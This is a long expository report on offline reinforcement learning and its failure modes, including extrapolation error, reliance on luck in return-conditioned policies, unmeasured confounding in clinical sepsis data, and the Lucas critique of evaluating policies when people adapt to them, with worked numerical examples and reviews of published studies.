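If people took one action 95% of the time and another 5%, and the new policy takes each half the time, the method lowers the estimated value of the rare action by 9α and raises that of the common one by about 0.5α. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimated value falls by about 4.3α. This average reduction is zero if the new policy takes each action as often as people did, and positive otherwise.

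Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, the policy's estimated value is very likely no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimates for single actions can still be too high. With more records, a smaller α is enough. In their experiments, the method often reached two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods. On several realistic datasets collected from people, it was the only method that beat plain cloning.

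A low estimate from this method may mean that a policy is bad or only that it is unfamiliar. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that treating the two alike can hurt performance. The paper mixed recordings of an expert with random movements on two simulated robots, and conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random movements rose. This may be because a good policy is far from mostly random behavior, so the formula penalizes it heavily. Engineers also have to choose α without being able to test the result. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they often use a fixed value between 1 and 10, or adjust it automatically so that the estimates stay cautious without becoming useless.

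### Asking for a high return

Some methods avoid value estimates. They train a network to predict which action a person took, given the situation and the total reward that followed (the return). To use the network, an engineer specifies a high return and has it take the actions it predicts. A well-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same kind of network as large language models.

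The method can fail when good results are partly luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, each of which the records contain a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. A small gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The remaining action is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. Now ask the policy for a reward of 1. Among the records with that reward, the share in which someone gambled is

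P(small gamble | reward 1) = (1/3 · 1/2) / (1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1) = 1/3

The policy therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time and the safe action two thirds of the time. Its average reward is

1/3 · (−2.5) + 2/3 · 1 ≈ −0.17

The policy loses money on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data would only make the estimate of 1/3 more precise. The network correctly predicts what people did in the games that paid 1, but those games leave out everyone who gambled and lost. The mistake is related to self-delusion, because the policy acts as though asking for a reward made a lucky result more likely.

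Paster and colleagues proved exactly when a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a goal, given unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole history. Let z be the goal. The condition is that, at every step,

P(next situation | history, action) = P(next situation | history, action, z achieved)

In other words, knowing that someone reached the goal must not change our estimate of how the world responded to their actions. The small gamble fails this test because it pays off 50% of the time overall, but 100% of the time in games where the player ended with 1.

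Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each game with the average return of games played the same way. One network sorts the recorded games into groups. A second tries to predict what happens next from the history and the group, and the first learns to choose groups that don't help with this prediction. The groups then can't separate lucky games from unlucky ones. They must still help to predict the player's actions, or the first network could put every game in one group. In the gambling example, the groups correspond to the three actions, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. A policy given a target average return of 1 then always takes the safe action.

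They tested it on this game and on two harder ones. One is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, so a player who stacks pieces there will sometimes win quickly. The other is a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible average in each game is 1.

| | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
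|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for the policy conditioned on a target return is uncertain. The paper's text reports no more than 0.2, and a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than any of these figures. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the records to all 5 million steps did not help the return-conditioned policy, as the theory predicts. On simulated robots, where luck matters little, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and its two competing networks can be hard to train.

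Conservative Q-learning also solved the gambling game, because it averages over wins and losses. But averaging removes the effect of luck only when the players couldn't foresee it. If the players who gambled had known how the gamble would turn out, the average in the records would overstate what gambling is worth to an AI without that knowledge.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors often choose treatments using information that is missing from the records. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

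| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 patients, 120 deaths | 100 patients, 40 deaths |
| Mild | 100 patients, 5 deaths | 400 patients, 40 deaths |
| All | 500 patients, 125 deaths (25%) | 500 patients, 80 deaths (16%) |

If the records don't include severity, an AI sees only the bottom row. It concludes that treatment raises the death rate from 16% to 25%, and it stops treating people. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same error in weighting that caused the reversal in the braking example. With severity in place of the hazard, the figures are:

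deaths among the treated = 0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 5% = 25%

deaths if everyone is treated = 0.5 · 30% + 0.5 · 5% = 17.5%

deaths among the untreated = 0.2 · 40% + 0.8 · 10% = 16%

deaths if no one is treated = 0.5 · 40% + 0.5 · 10% = 25%

The doctors' own death rate is 20.5%. The AI expects to lower it to 16% by treating no one, and raises it to 25%.

The remedies for extrapolation error don't help here. Doctors chose each option for half the patients, so both options satisfy the batch constraint, and conservative Q-learning doesn't penalize one more than the other. Kumar and colleagues' lower bound assumes that the recorded results are the ones the actions cause. Data from more patients would only make the AI more certain of the wrong answer. But if the records included severity, the AI could compare patients within each row of the table and find that treatment helps both groups.

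*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The rule was accurate for patients who would still receive that care, but using it to send patients with asthma home could have killed them. The researchers noticed the problem because the model consisted of readable rules. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see.

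### The dispute over sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid to give and when to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned from intensive-care records. The system sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, with a reward based on 90-day survival. The paper reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. In a separate set of patients, the death rate was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the system's.

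The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example above, never treating anyone is the worst policy, yet patients whose care matched it died less often (16%) than those whose care didn't (25%).

The first finding depends on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a new policy from records of an old one. The usual method weights each patient by the ratio from the start of this report, the product of π/b over all the steps of the patient's stay. Patients whose doctors did what the new policy would do get a high weight and the others get little or none, so the estimate depends on few patients. For example, if a policy always picks one dose and doctors pick that dose half the time, they will pick it at every step of a 20-step stay about once in a million stays. The doctors' probabilities b also have to be estimated, and the estimate of the policy's value is wrong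 if the doctors acted on something unrecorded.

Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of their estimates. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the evaluation of such a policy discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that their own system doesn't benefit from this, because it recommends higher doses of vasopressors than doctors give on average, whereas a system strongly biased toward healthy patients would mostly recommend no drugs. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

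Their reply explains why the zero-drug score is wrong, but it doesn't show that the system's own score is right, because the same kind of calculation produced both. A policy that gives some drugs can still score higher because it is compared with easier patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes how a policy of never treating critical patients could get a high score. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the ones who died would get weights near zero and drop out of the estimate. The paper doesn't use statistical off-policy evaluation, citing earlier work in which the best methods could fail to distinguish obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones.

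Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model of how patients respond by simulating the doctors' own decisions. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the true rate was 22.5%. The match shows that the model reproduces the records, but a confounded model can do that too. In the example, a model with no information about severity would predict the doctors' 20.5% exactly and still be wrong about what happens if the doctors stop treating people.

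They replied that the system suggests only decisions that doctors take fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (*Trajectory Inspection*, 2020) rebuilt the system from its published code and looked at the exceptions. They found 15 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. One of these states appeared 632 times in the data, and the patients' measurements in it were mostly normal. Doctors most often gave very little fluid and no vasopressors, which they did in 161 cases. The system recommended 848 milliliters of fluid and a substantial vasopressor dose, which doctors had chosen 6 times.

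Ji and colleagues then read the notes of a patient in that state. She was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were already removing excess fluid. The system would have restarted both treatments, which risked putting fluid in her lungs. Some simulations predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which no hospital would allow. In another case, the patient was alive after 90 days in every simulation, but the real patient died. The notes describe advanced lung cancer, which was not among the vital signs, laboratory values and treatments the system used.

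Extrapolation error and confounding can reinforce each other. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2019 argument that value learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die whatever doctors do, so the common treatments have low estimated values. A rare treatment can have a high estimated value because a few patients who received it happened to survive, and it is then recommended because its estimate is the highest.

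The bias can also be toward too little treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a similar system on 21,189 intensive-care stays and found that it was biased against aggressive treatment when patients in septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, shared a state with healthier patients. Within such a state, doctors gave the two groups very different vasopressor doses, a sign that they were using information the state left out. The researchers then defined states by the combinations of measurements that best predicted treatments and outcomes. Doctors had treated the patients within each of these new states more similarly.

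The remedy reduced the bias but probably did not remove it. Even with the new states, a policy of giving no vasopressors and the least fluid scored about as well as the doctors, which is hard to believe for septic shock. The system also rejected 69.9% of the doctors' decisions with 99% confidence. That confidence accounts only for error from the limited number of patients, so it would be just as high if the doctors had good reasons that nobody recorded.

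End-of-life care introduces a further distortion. When a family and doctors decide to keep a dying patient comfortable, the doctors stop treatment and the patient dies. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) warn in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that a policy may learn from these patients to withdraw treatment in similar cases, without accounting for the fact that the doctors had stopped trying to save them. Ji and colleagues' cohort excludes some of these patients, those who died soon after their vasopressors stopped.

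Both sides of the original dispute agree that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and said it needed testing on new patients before any clinical use.

### Bounding or correcting the bias

Newer methods replace the assumption that nothing is missing from the records with a weaker one. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on how much the hidden factors affect the doctors' choices. Learning those factors would change a patient's odds of treatment (the chance of being treated divided by the chance of not being treated) by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

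In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the right limit is Γ = 4. Under this limit, a treated patient's true chance of treatment was somewhere between 20% and 80%. To estimate what would happen if doctors treated all 1,000 people, each of the 500 treated patients can therefore stand for as few as 1.25 people or as many as 5. In the worst case, 100 of the 125 who died stand for 5 people each and everyone else for 1.25, which gives 531 deaths. In the best case, all 125 stand for 1.25 people each, which gives 156. The same reasoning applies to the untreated:

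| | Best case | Truth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 15.6% die | 17.5% | 53.1% |
| Treat no one | 10% die | 25% | 40% |

Both ranges contain the true value, but they overlap too much to show which policy is better. A method that picks the policy with the best worst case would wrongly choose to treat no one. Hess and colleagues also extend their method to compare a new policy with current practice. In this example, neither policy is sure to beat the doctors' 20.5%, so the safe decision is to keep their current practice.

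The paper gives a direct formula for the narrowest range that the assumption allows, and an estimator that makes the best use of limited data. This approach did better than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. But Γ has to be chosen using medical knowledge or a rule of thumb, because it can't be estimated from the records. If Γ is too small, the range may not contain the true value.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, place no limit on the hidden factors and need only a known maximum reward. They count the recorded results for people who took an action and assume the best possible result for everyone else. If the reward is 1 for survival, treating everyone in the example saves at most

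0.5 · 75% + 0.5 · 100% = 87.5%

The true figure is 82.5%. For treating no one, the upper bound is 92% and the true figure is 75%. Such bounds are too loose for choosing a treatment, but Li and colleagues use them to guide an agent that will then learn by acting. If a bound is much too high, the agent wastes some attempts, but the results correct its estimate.

They illustrate the need for this with a walking robot that is either steady or unsteady. The true value of being steady is 5.5, slightly higher than the 5.0 for being unsteady. A skilled demonstrator can sense the step size the robot needs, which the records omit. Standard methods applied to this demonstrator's data give both conditions a value of 10, so steadiness seems to bring no benefit. With data from a demonstrator who always picks the wrong step, the same methods give −42 for being steady and −23 for being unsteady. Hidden information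 can therefore make a situation look better or worse than it is, depending on who supplied the records.

Errors in the recorded actions need a different correction. A hospital may record a drug that a nurse gave late or not at all. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) uses the patient's next condition as another clue to which treatment the patient really received. The method assumes that the record is more accurate than a guess, and that recording errors are unrelated to the patient's later progress once the condition and the true treatment are known. It also assumes that doctors chose the treatment using only the recorded condition, so it doesn't deal with hidden severity.

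Stronger assumptions make it possible to correct the bias instead of only bounding it. Liao and colleagues combine several datasets and look for variables that can stand in for an experiment. One kind is an instrument, which affects the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose patients in the example are randomly assigned to one of two doctors, and one doctor's treatment rate is ten percentage points higher for both severe and mild cases. That doctor's patients would have a death rate 0.75 percentage points lower. Dividing 0.75 by 0.10 gives 7.5 points, which is exactly the difference in death rate between treating everyone and treating no one, and the calculation doesn't require measuring severity.

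The method can also use proxies, recorded variables that partly reflect the hidden factor, and negative controls, variables that the treatment can't affect or that can't affect the outcome. A correlation where there should be no effect reveals the hidden factor's influence. The method adds pessimism to guard against the remaining statistical error, and its policy provably approaches the best one as the data grow. The evidence so far consists of proofs and numerical experiments. The proofs require that the proxies carry enough information about the hidden factor and that the researchers have correctly identified what differs between the datasets. The instrument has a similar weakness. If the doctor who treats more patients is also more skilled, the estimated effect of the treatment will include the effect of the skill, and the treatment records alone may not show the mistake.

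## How people respond when the rules change: the Lucas critique

A drug has the same effect on a patient whether a doctor or an AI chose the dose, but people's choices are harder to predict because they depend partly on what people expect from others. Pedestrians, for example, may behave differently around cars that always yield. Economists ran into this problem early because governments have long used statistical models of past behavior to set taxes and interest rates. A government's policy, in the everyday sense, corresponds here to an AI's policy.

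### Decision rules that depend on the government's rule

In 1976, Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, set out the method that economists then used to compare government policies. They described the economy with an equation:

y′ = F(y, x, θ, ε)

y is the present state of the economy (such as prices and unemployment), x is what the government does, ε is chance, and y′ is the state of the economy in the next period. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, such as the share of any extra income they spend. Economists estimated θ from historical records. To predict the effect of a new tax, they changed x, kept θ the same and ran the equation forward.

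The government's actions follow a rule too:

x = G(y, λ, η)

The numbers in λ describe the rule, such as how far the central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises by one point, and η stands for random departures from it. Lucas argued that θ depends on λ. Households and firms plan ahead, so their decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, and a new rule changes what they should expect. The economy therefore follows

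y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

A new rule changes both what the government does and how people respond to any given action. The standard method left out the change in people's responses. An engineer would make the same mistake by replacing a human driver with an AI and assuming that other road users will respond to each of the car's actions as they did before.

The argument holds only if people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, people notice that the rule has changed, and the estimated equation includes their decisions and not only physical facts, such as how fast a machine wears out. Lucas thought that people can safely ignore the future only in trivial problems. He was less sure that they notice a change. If a government changes its behavior without saying so, people find out gradually, and at first the change may look like random noise. Their decision rules then shift in ways that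 an outside economist can't predict. He concluded that economists can predict the effects only of rules that the public understands, so a government that wants to know how citizens will respond has to tell them what it is doing.

A model can still forecast well while the old rule is in force. Lucas accepted that the large models of his day were good at forecasting the next few quarters, but he noted that forecasters re-estimated their equations often, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted an equation's constant whenever its recent errors all ran in one direction. These habits make sense if the model's parameters, θ, drift. When θ takes a random step each quarter, recent data support a good short forecast, but uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. Accurate short forecasts are therefore no evidence that a model can compare long-term policies. Similarly, a low error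 on held-out recordings isn't enough to show that a cloned policy can drive.

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits raise investment, assuming each credit was permanent. But a government that wants firms to invest during a recession needs them to think the credit is temporary, so they buy now instead of later.

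In this example, a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas used an interest rate of 14% and assumed that equipment loses 15% of its capacity each year. A firm that buys the machine without a credit has given up $114 by the following year, counting interest, and still owns 85% of a machine. The year's use costs the firm $114 minus the value of that used machine. If new machines will carry a credit next year, the used one will be worth less, because buyers can get a new one for less. The table ignores the tax on profits, which would scale all the savings equally.

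| What the firm faces | Price paid, with interest | Value left after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, none expected | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| No credit now, a one-in-five chance of one next year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| Credit this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by $2.90. Suppose instead that firms are used to credits that last one year and return after an average of five years without one. Such a credit lowers the cost by $13.10, from $30.70 to $17.60. Investment in Lucas's model responds in proportion to this cost, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect that the standard estimate gives. If the credit came every other year, the ratio would be about 7. These ratios assume firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and Lucas thought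 realistic delays would make the ratios somewhat smaller.

### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that in some country the true relation is

u = 5 − 0.5 · (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate in percent, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than they expected, labor becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, and firms hire more people. Inflation that everyone expected has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

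The central bank has kept inflation near 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. In some years inflation is 1% and unemployment is 5.5%. In others inflation is 3% and unemployment is 4.5%. An economist who fits a line to these years finds

u = 6 − 0.5 · π

The line fits perfectly, and it will predict next year's unemployment correctly if the bank goes on as before. It also implies that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. This would happen in the first year, as long as the inflation came as a surprise. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation remains higher than before.

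The constant in the fitted line is one of the numbers in θ, and the inflation rate that the bank aims for is λ. When people expect what the bank aims for, the constant is

θ(λ) = 5 + 0.5 · λ

so it is 6 when the bank aims for 2% and 8 when it aims for 6%.

How long the gain lasts depends on how fast people learn. If expectations close half of the remaining gap each year, unemployment will be 3%, 4%, 4.5% and 4.75% in the first four years. If the bank later returns inflation to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment will jump to 7%. Humphrey (1986) describes how the curve shifted as governments tried to move their economies along it, accepting more inflation for less unemployment. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated a general version in 1975, now known as Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

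The slope can depend on policy as well. In Lucas's own model of the curve, sellers who see the price of their product rise can't immediately tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. Producing more makes sense only if demand for their own product has grown. They therefore respond to a share of any unexpected rise in the general price level, equal to

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

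Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If an erratic central bank then makes the typical surprise three times as large, σ² becomes nine times as large and the share falls to one tenth, so the bank gets less from each surprise.

### Relations that survive a change of rule

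Economists had worried about this before 1976, and Lucas credited several of them, including Jacob Marschak. In 1944, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea using the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can give a precise relation between how far the driver presses the throttle and how fast the car goes. But that relation may stop holding if part of the car changes, while the laws of mechanics that govern the engine still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change.

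Economists now usually call numbers that stay the same under every government rule in question "policy-invariant parameters". The usual candidates describe people's tastes and the available technology. In the unemployment example, the 5 and the 0.5 in the true relation are policy-invariant if the bank changes only its target, but the 6 in the fitted line is not.

We can't tell the two kinds of number apart using records from a single regime. While everyone expects 2% inflation, the fitted line and the true relation give the same unemployment rate every year. Thomas Sargent made this point in 1976, as Vansteenberghe (2026) recounts in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. He argued that two equations can fit equally well under the current rule and differ only in whether they still hold under a new one. More data of the same kind won't help, as with the brake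 light that always comes on when the driver brakes.

An economist doesn't always need to know every policy-invariant number. Marschak advised working out which combinations a particular decision requires, since these are often easier to estimate. For example, the fitted line is enough if the bank will keep aiming for 2%.

### How much it matters in the data

Most economists accept the logic of the critique but disagree about how much θ changes in practice. The usual test case is October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, changed its procedures under Paul Volcker and began to fight inflation much harder. If the critique matters in practice, equations fitted to earlier data should have failed afterward. Olivier Blanchard examined the episode in 1984 and found little sign of a shift in the Phillips curve.

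Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, compared two kinds of model across the same change. Backward-looking models, like the ones Lucas criticized, predict inflation and output from their past values. Forward-looking models assume that people anticipate the future correctly on average, and economists developed them to stay accurate when policy changes. The backward-looking model, fitted to data up to September 1979, still predicted inflation well afterward. The correlation between its predictions and actual inflation was 0.80 before the change and 0.93 between the change and 1997. For the better of two forward-looking models, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.64.

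Estrella and Fuhrer also tested whether each model's parameters had changed in 1979. If the backward-looking model's parameters had stayed the same, a difference as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 35% of the time. For the better forward-looking model, the figure was 0.15%. But when they searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming 1979, they found evidence that the backward-looking model had shifted in 1983, and they concluded that none of the models was stable over the whole period.

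These results don't show that people ignore future policy. A forward-looking model can fail because it describes people's goals or expectations wrongly. A backward-looking model can stay accurate because the change of policy was small. It can also stay accurate because people do base their expectations on past inflation and kept doing so after 1979, in which case one of the critique's premises is false.

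Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tested whether the Federal Reserve's rule changes were too small to matter. He simulated an economy in which people anticipate policy, so the critique applies by construction. He gave its central bank the rule changes that economists had estimated for the Fed, then fitted a backward-looking model to the resulting data. The fitted model was very stable, and he concluded that the critique had only modest empirical importance for this period.

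How much θ changes depends on how far λ moves and how sensitive θ is to it. One of the formulas Rudebusch uses shows how large the change can be. Suppose a central bank that had raised interest rates by 1.1 points for each point of inflation starts to raise them by 2.5 points, and doubles its response to output. If people give moderate weight to the future, the share of the output gap (how far output is above or below its normal level) that carries over from one period to the next falls only from 0.92 to 0.88. In an extreme case where people give most of the weight to the future, it falls from 0.65 to 0.37.

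A test may find no change because it is too weak to detect one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique matters and found that a common test could not detect this in small samples. Rudebusch objected that this kind of simulated economy doesn't move much like the real one. Vansteenberghe notes that Rudebusch, in a later version of his paper, thought it unlikely that weak tests explained the apparent stability.

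But *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) identified a weakness in the usual tests, which assume that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after a policy change. A new rule can change the size of those errors too, and the American economy became much steadier after the early 1980s. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this, the tests detected shifts in both their simulated data and the actual American data.

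Studies that cover longer periods also disagree. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith found sizable shifts in how wages responded to inflation, using British records from 1857 to 1987 and American records from 1892 to 1987. The two largest shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, reports that support for the critique disappears once studies with questionable equations are discounted. It is plausible that obvious changes to the whole monetary system, like those in 1914 and the 1970s, alter people's behavior visibly, while a new interest-rate rule has effects too small to find in a few decades of quarterly data.

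More recently, the Phillips curve has become flatter, meaning that unemployment and inflation no longer move together as closely. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, as described by Vansteenberghe, attribute the change to better monetary policy. Booms in demand raise inflation and lower unemployment, which produces the classic curve, while jumps in the price of oil raise both inflation and unemployment. A central bank that reacts quickly to booms keeps them from affecting inflation much, so oil shocks and similar events account for more of the inflation that remains. The recorded curve then flattens, even if firms set prices as they did before.

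Vansteenberghe counts this as confirming the Lucas critique. The recorded relation did depend on the government's rule, but the mechanism resembles the confounding in the braking example more than a change in people's decision rules. The bank acts because it expects a boom, and its actions affect which combinations of events appear in the records.

### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed that economists can sometimes use past central bank surprises to predict the effects of a new rule without working out how θ depends on λ. Wang (2026) explains in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* that this method works if policy affects people only through the path of interest rates they expect. They then respond the same way whether that path comes from a new rule or from an announced exception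 to the old one.

Here is an invented example. When the price of oil jumps, a central bank usually raises interest rates by one point for two years, and unemployment rises by 1.5 points. Someone proposes a rule that would raise rates for only one year. In the past, the bank has sometimes surprised people by announcing an extra point for two years, which raised unemployment by 0.8 points. At other times it announced an extra point for one year, which raised unemployment by 0.3 points. Adding the one-year surprise to the usual response and subtracting the two-year surprise leaves rates one point higher for one year, as the new rule would. The predicted rise in unemployment is

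1.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 1.0 point

The calculation allows for changes in people's expectations, because people heard those announcements and adjusted their plans. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, point out that the method applies to linear models, where effects add up and doubling a surprise doubles its effect. The method also needs several distinct kinds of surprise. If the bank had only announced two-year increases, no combination of them would produce a one-year increase. The same need for coverage limits offline reinforcement learning.

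A correlation can also change even when the path people expect stays the same. In Lucas's model of sellers, a more erratic policy raises σ², which weakens sellers' response to surprises. An estimate based on past surprises under a steady policy would therefore overstate the effect of surprises under an erratic one.

Another approach relies on people not noticing the change in policy. If a central bank departs slightly from its rule for a few months, people may mistake the departure for the ordinary randomness η and not change their expectations, so θ stays the same. Wang warns that this assumption becomes hard to believe when the departures are large, persistent and all in one direction, since a change of rule would look the same. Kitagawa and Martinalli ran into this problem when they calculated the best path for American interest rates in 2006 and 2007. Following that path without an announcement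 would have required large surprises several quarters in a row.

Lucas had already objected to relying on slow adjustment. When everyone knows an income tax surcharge is temporary, people immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income because they expect their income to recover. Even where people adjust slowly, the calculation should include the eventual harm from that adjustment. The fitted Phillips curve roughly predicted the first stage of early 1970s inflation, but not the later shift in the curve.

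The more people encounter an AI, the more it changes the rules they respond to. Pedestrians have no chance to learn that one test car always yields, but they can learn it when a hundred thousand such cars are on the road. A trial with a few cars may therefore correctly predict accidents for those cars but not for a city full of them.

### Tests on machine learning

*Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) tested whether models that simply learn from records fail when a government changes people's incentives. In the late 1990s, Mexico's Progresa program offered poor families money for each child who attended at least 85% of school days. Its experiment randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and compared them with 186 others. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had used the experiment to check a structural model, which describes how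 parents decide about schooling and having children.

Chen trained five common machine-learning methods on families that had received no payments, then used them to predict school attendance for families that did receive payments in 1998. Across eight groups of children, the average error was between 2.15 and 2.54 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. The largest improvements were for teenagers who were behind in school but had finished primary education. The structural model overestimated attendance in this group by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much for programs of this kind.

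The details weaken that conclusion. Two of the methods, which both sort children using a tree of yes-or-no questions, captured no effect of the payments, yet they too had smaller average errors than the structural model. One of them, CART, did not use household income, so extra money could not change its predictions. It also overestimated attendance among unpaid girls aged 12 to 15 in 1998, predicting 73.7% when 67.3% attended. In the villages with payments, it predicted 80.3% for girls that age, and 76.2% attended. A method that generally overestimates attendance can come close to the truth for paid families without capturing how they respond to money.

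The other three methods could treat a payment as extra income, and the records already covered families with a range of incomes. The effects of cash payments may therefore be easier to predict than those of a rule with no precedent in the data.

The learned models did worse when Chen simulated families from marriage onward. The structural model's errors stayed within about 10 points, while some of the learned models missed by 30 or more. The simulation needed predictions of income, pregnancy and failed school years, and errors in these built up over time. But the simulation covered only families without payments, so it doesn't test how well the models predict responses to a new rule.

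Gupta and Imas, in *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, tested a more powerful method in a simulated economy where people anticipate the central bank's decisions. They trained a transformer on its data, then tested the transformer's predictions under parameters that were not used in training. Over 50 periods, the predictions of output, inflation and interest rates closely followed the true values. Their average squared error was about a tenth of that of a linear model like the ones Lucas criticized.

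In a harder test, the transformer had to predict how the economy responds over time to a single shock, such as an unexpected change in the interest rate. It usually got the direction of the first response and the approximate size of the later effects right. But its predictions fluctuated too much and sometimes had the wrong sign in between. Gupta and Imas took this as a sign that it had not fully learned how the economy works.

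The comparison with the linear model was also uneven because the transformer received the simulated economy's true parameters and shocks, which no real forecaster has. After readers raised the issue, Gupta and Imas ran another experiment in which the transformer was given only the economic data, and it still clearly outperformed a Kalman filter, a standard forecasting method. They don't report whether that version could also predict the effects of shocks under an unfamiliar rule.

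The original experiment is close to what Lucas recommended. He wrote that economists' task was to estimate the function θ(λ), and a model trained on many simulated economies with labeled parameters has the data to do so. *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, a reply to the experiment, points out that real history has had only one Great Recession and one COVID shock, so a model trained on economic statistics would have little to learn from. It proposes instead using language models, which could read a central bank's speeches and the news, as people do, and reason about how people would react. The reply reports no test of this, so it doesn't show whether such a model could predict people's responses to a rule that no government has tried.

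## Using models of people to choose an AI's actions

Engineers who expect people to respond to an AI can train it with a model of those people. They first fit the model to records of human behavior, then search for the AI's best response to the model.

Write c for people's true rule of behavior, ĉ for the fitted model, and J(π, c) for the average result when an AI with policy π deals with people who follow c. The second step picks the policy π with the highest J(π, ĉ). Once the AI is in use, people may change their rule to some c′, and the result then differs from the forecast by

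J(π, c′) − J(π, ĉ) = [J(π, c) − J(π, ĉ)] + [J(π, c′) − J(π, c)]

The first bracketed term is the error in the model of people. The second is the effect of people's adaptation, which is the subject of the Lucas critique.

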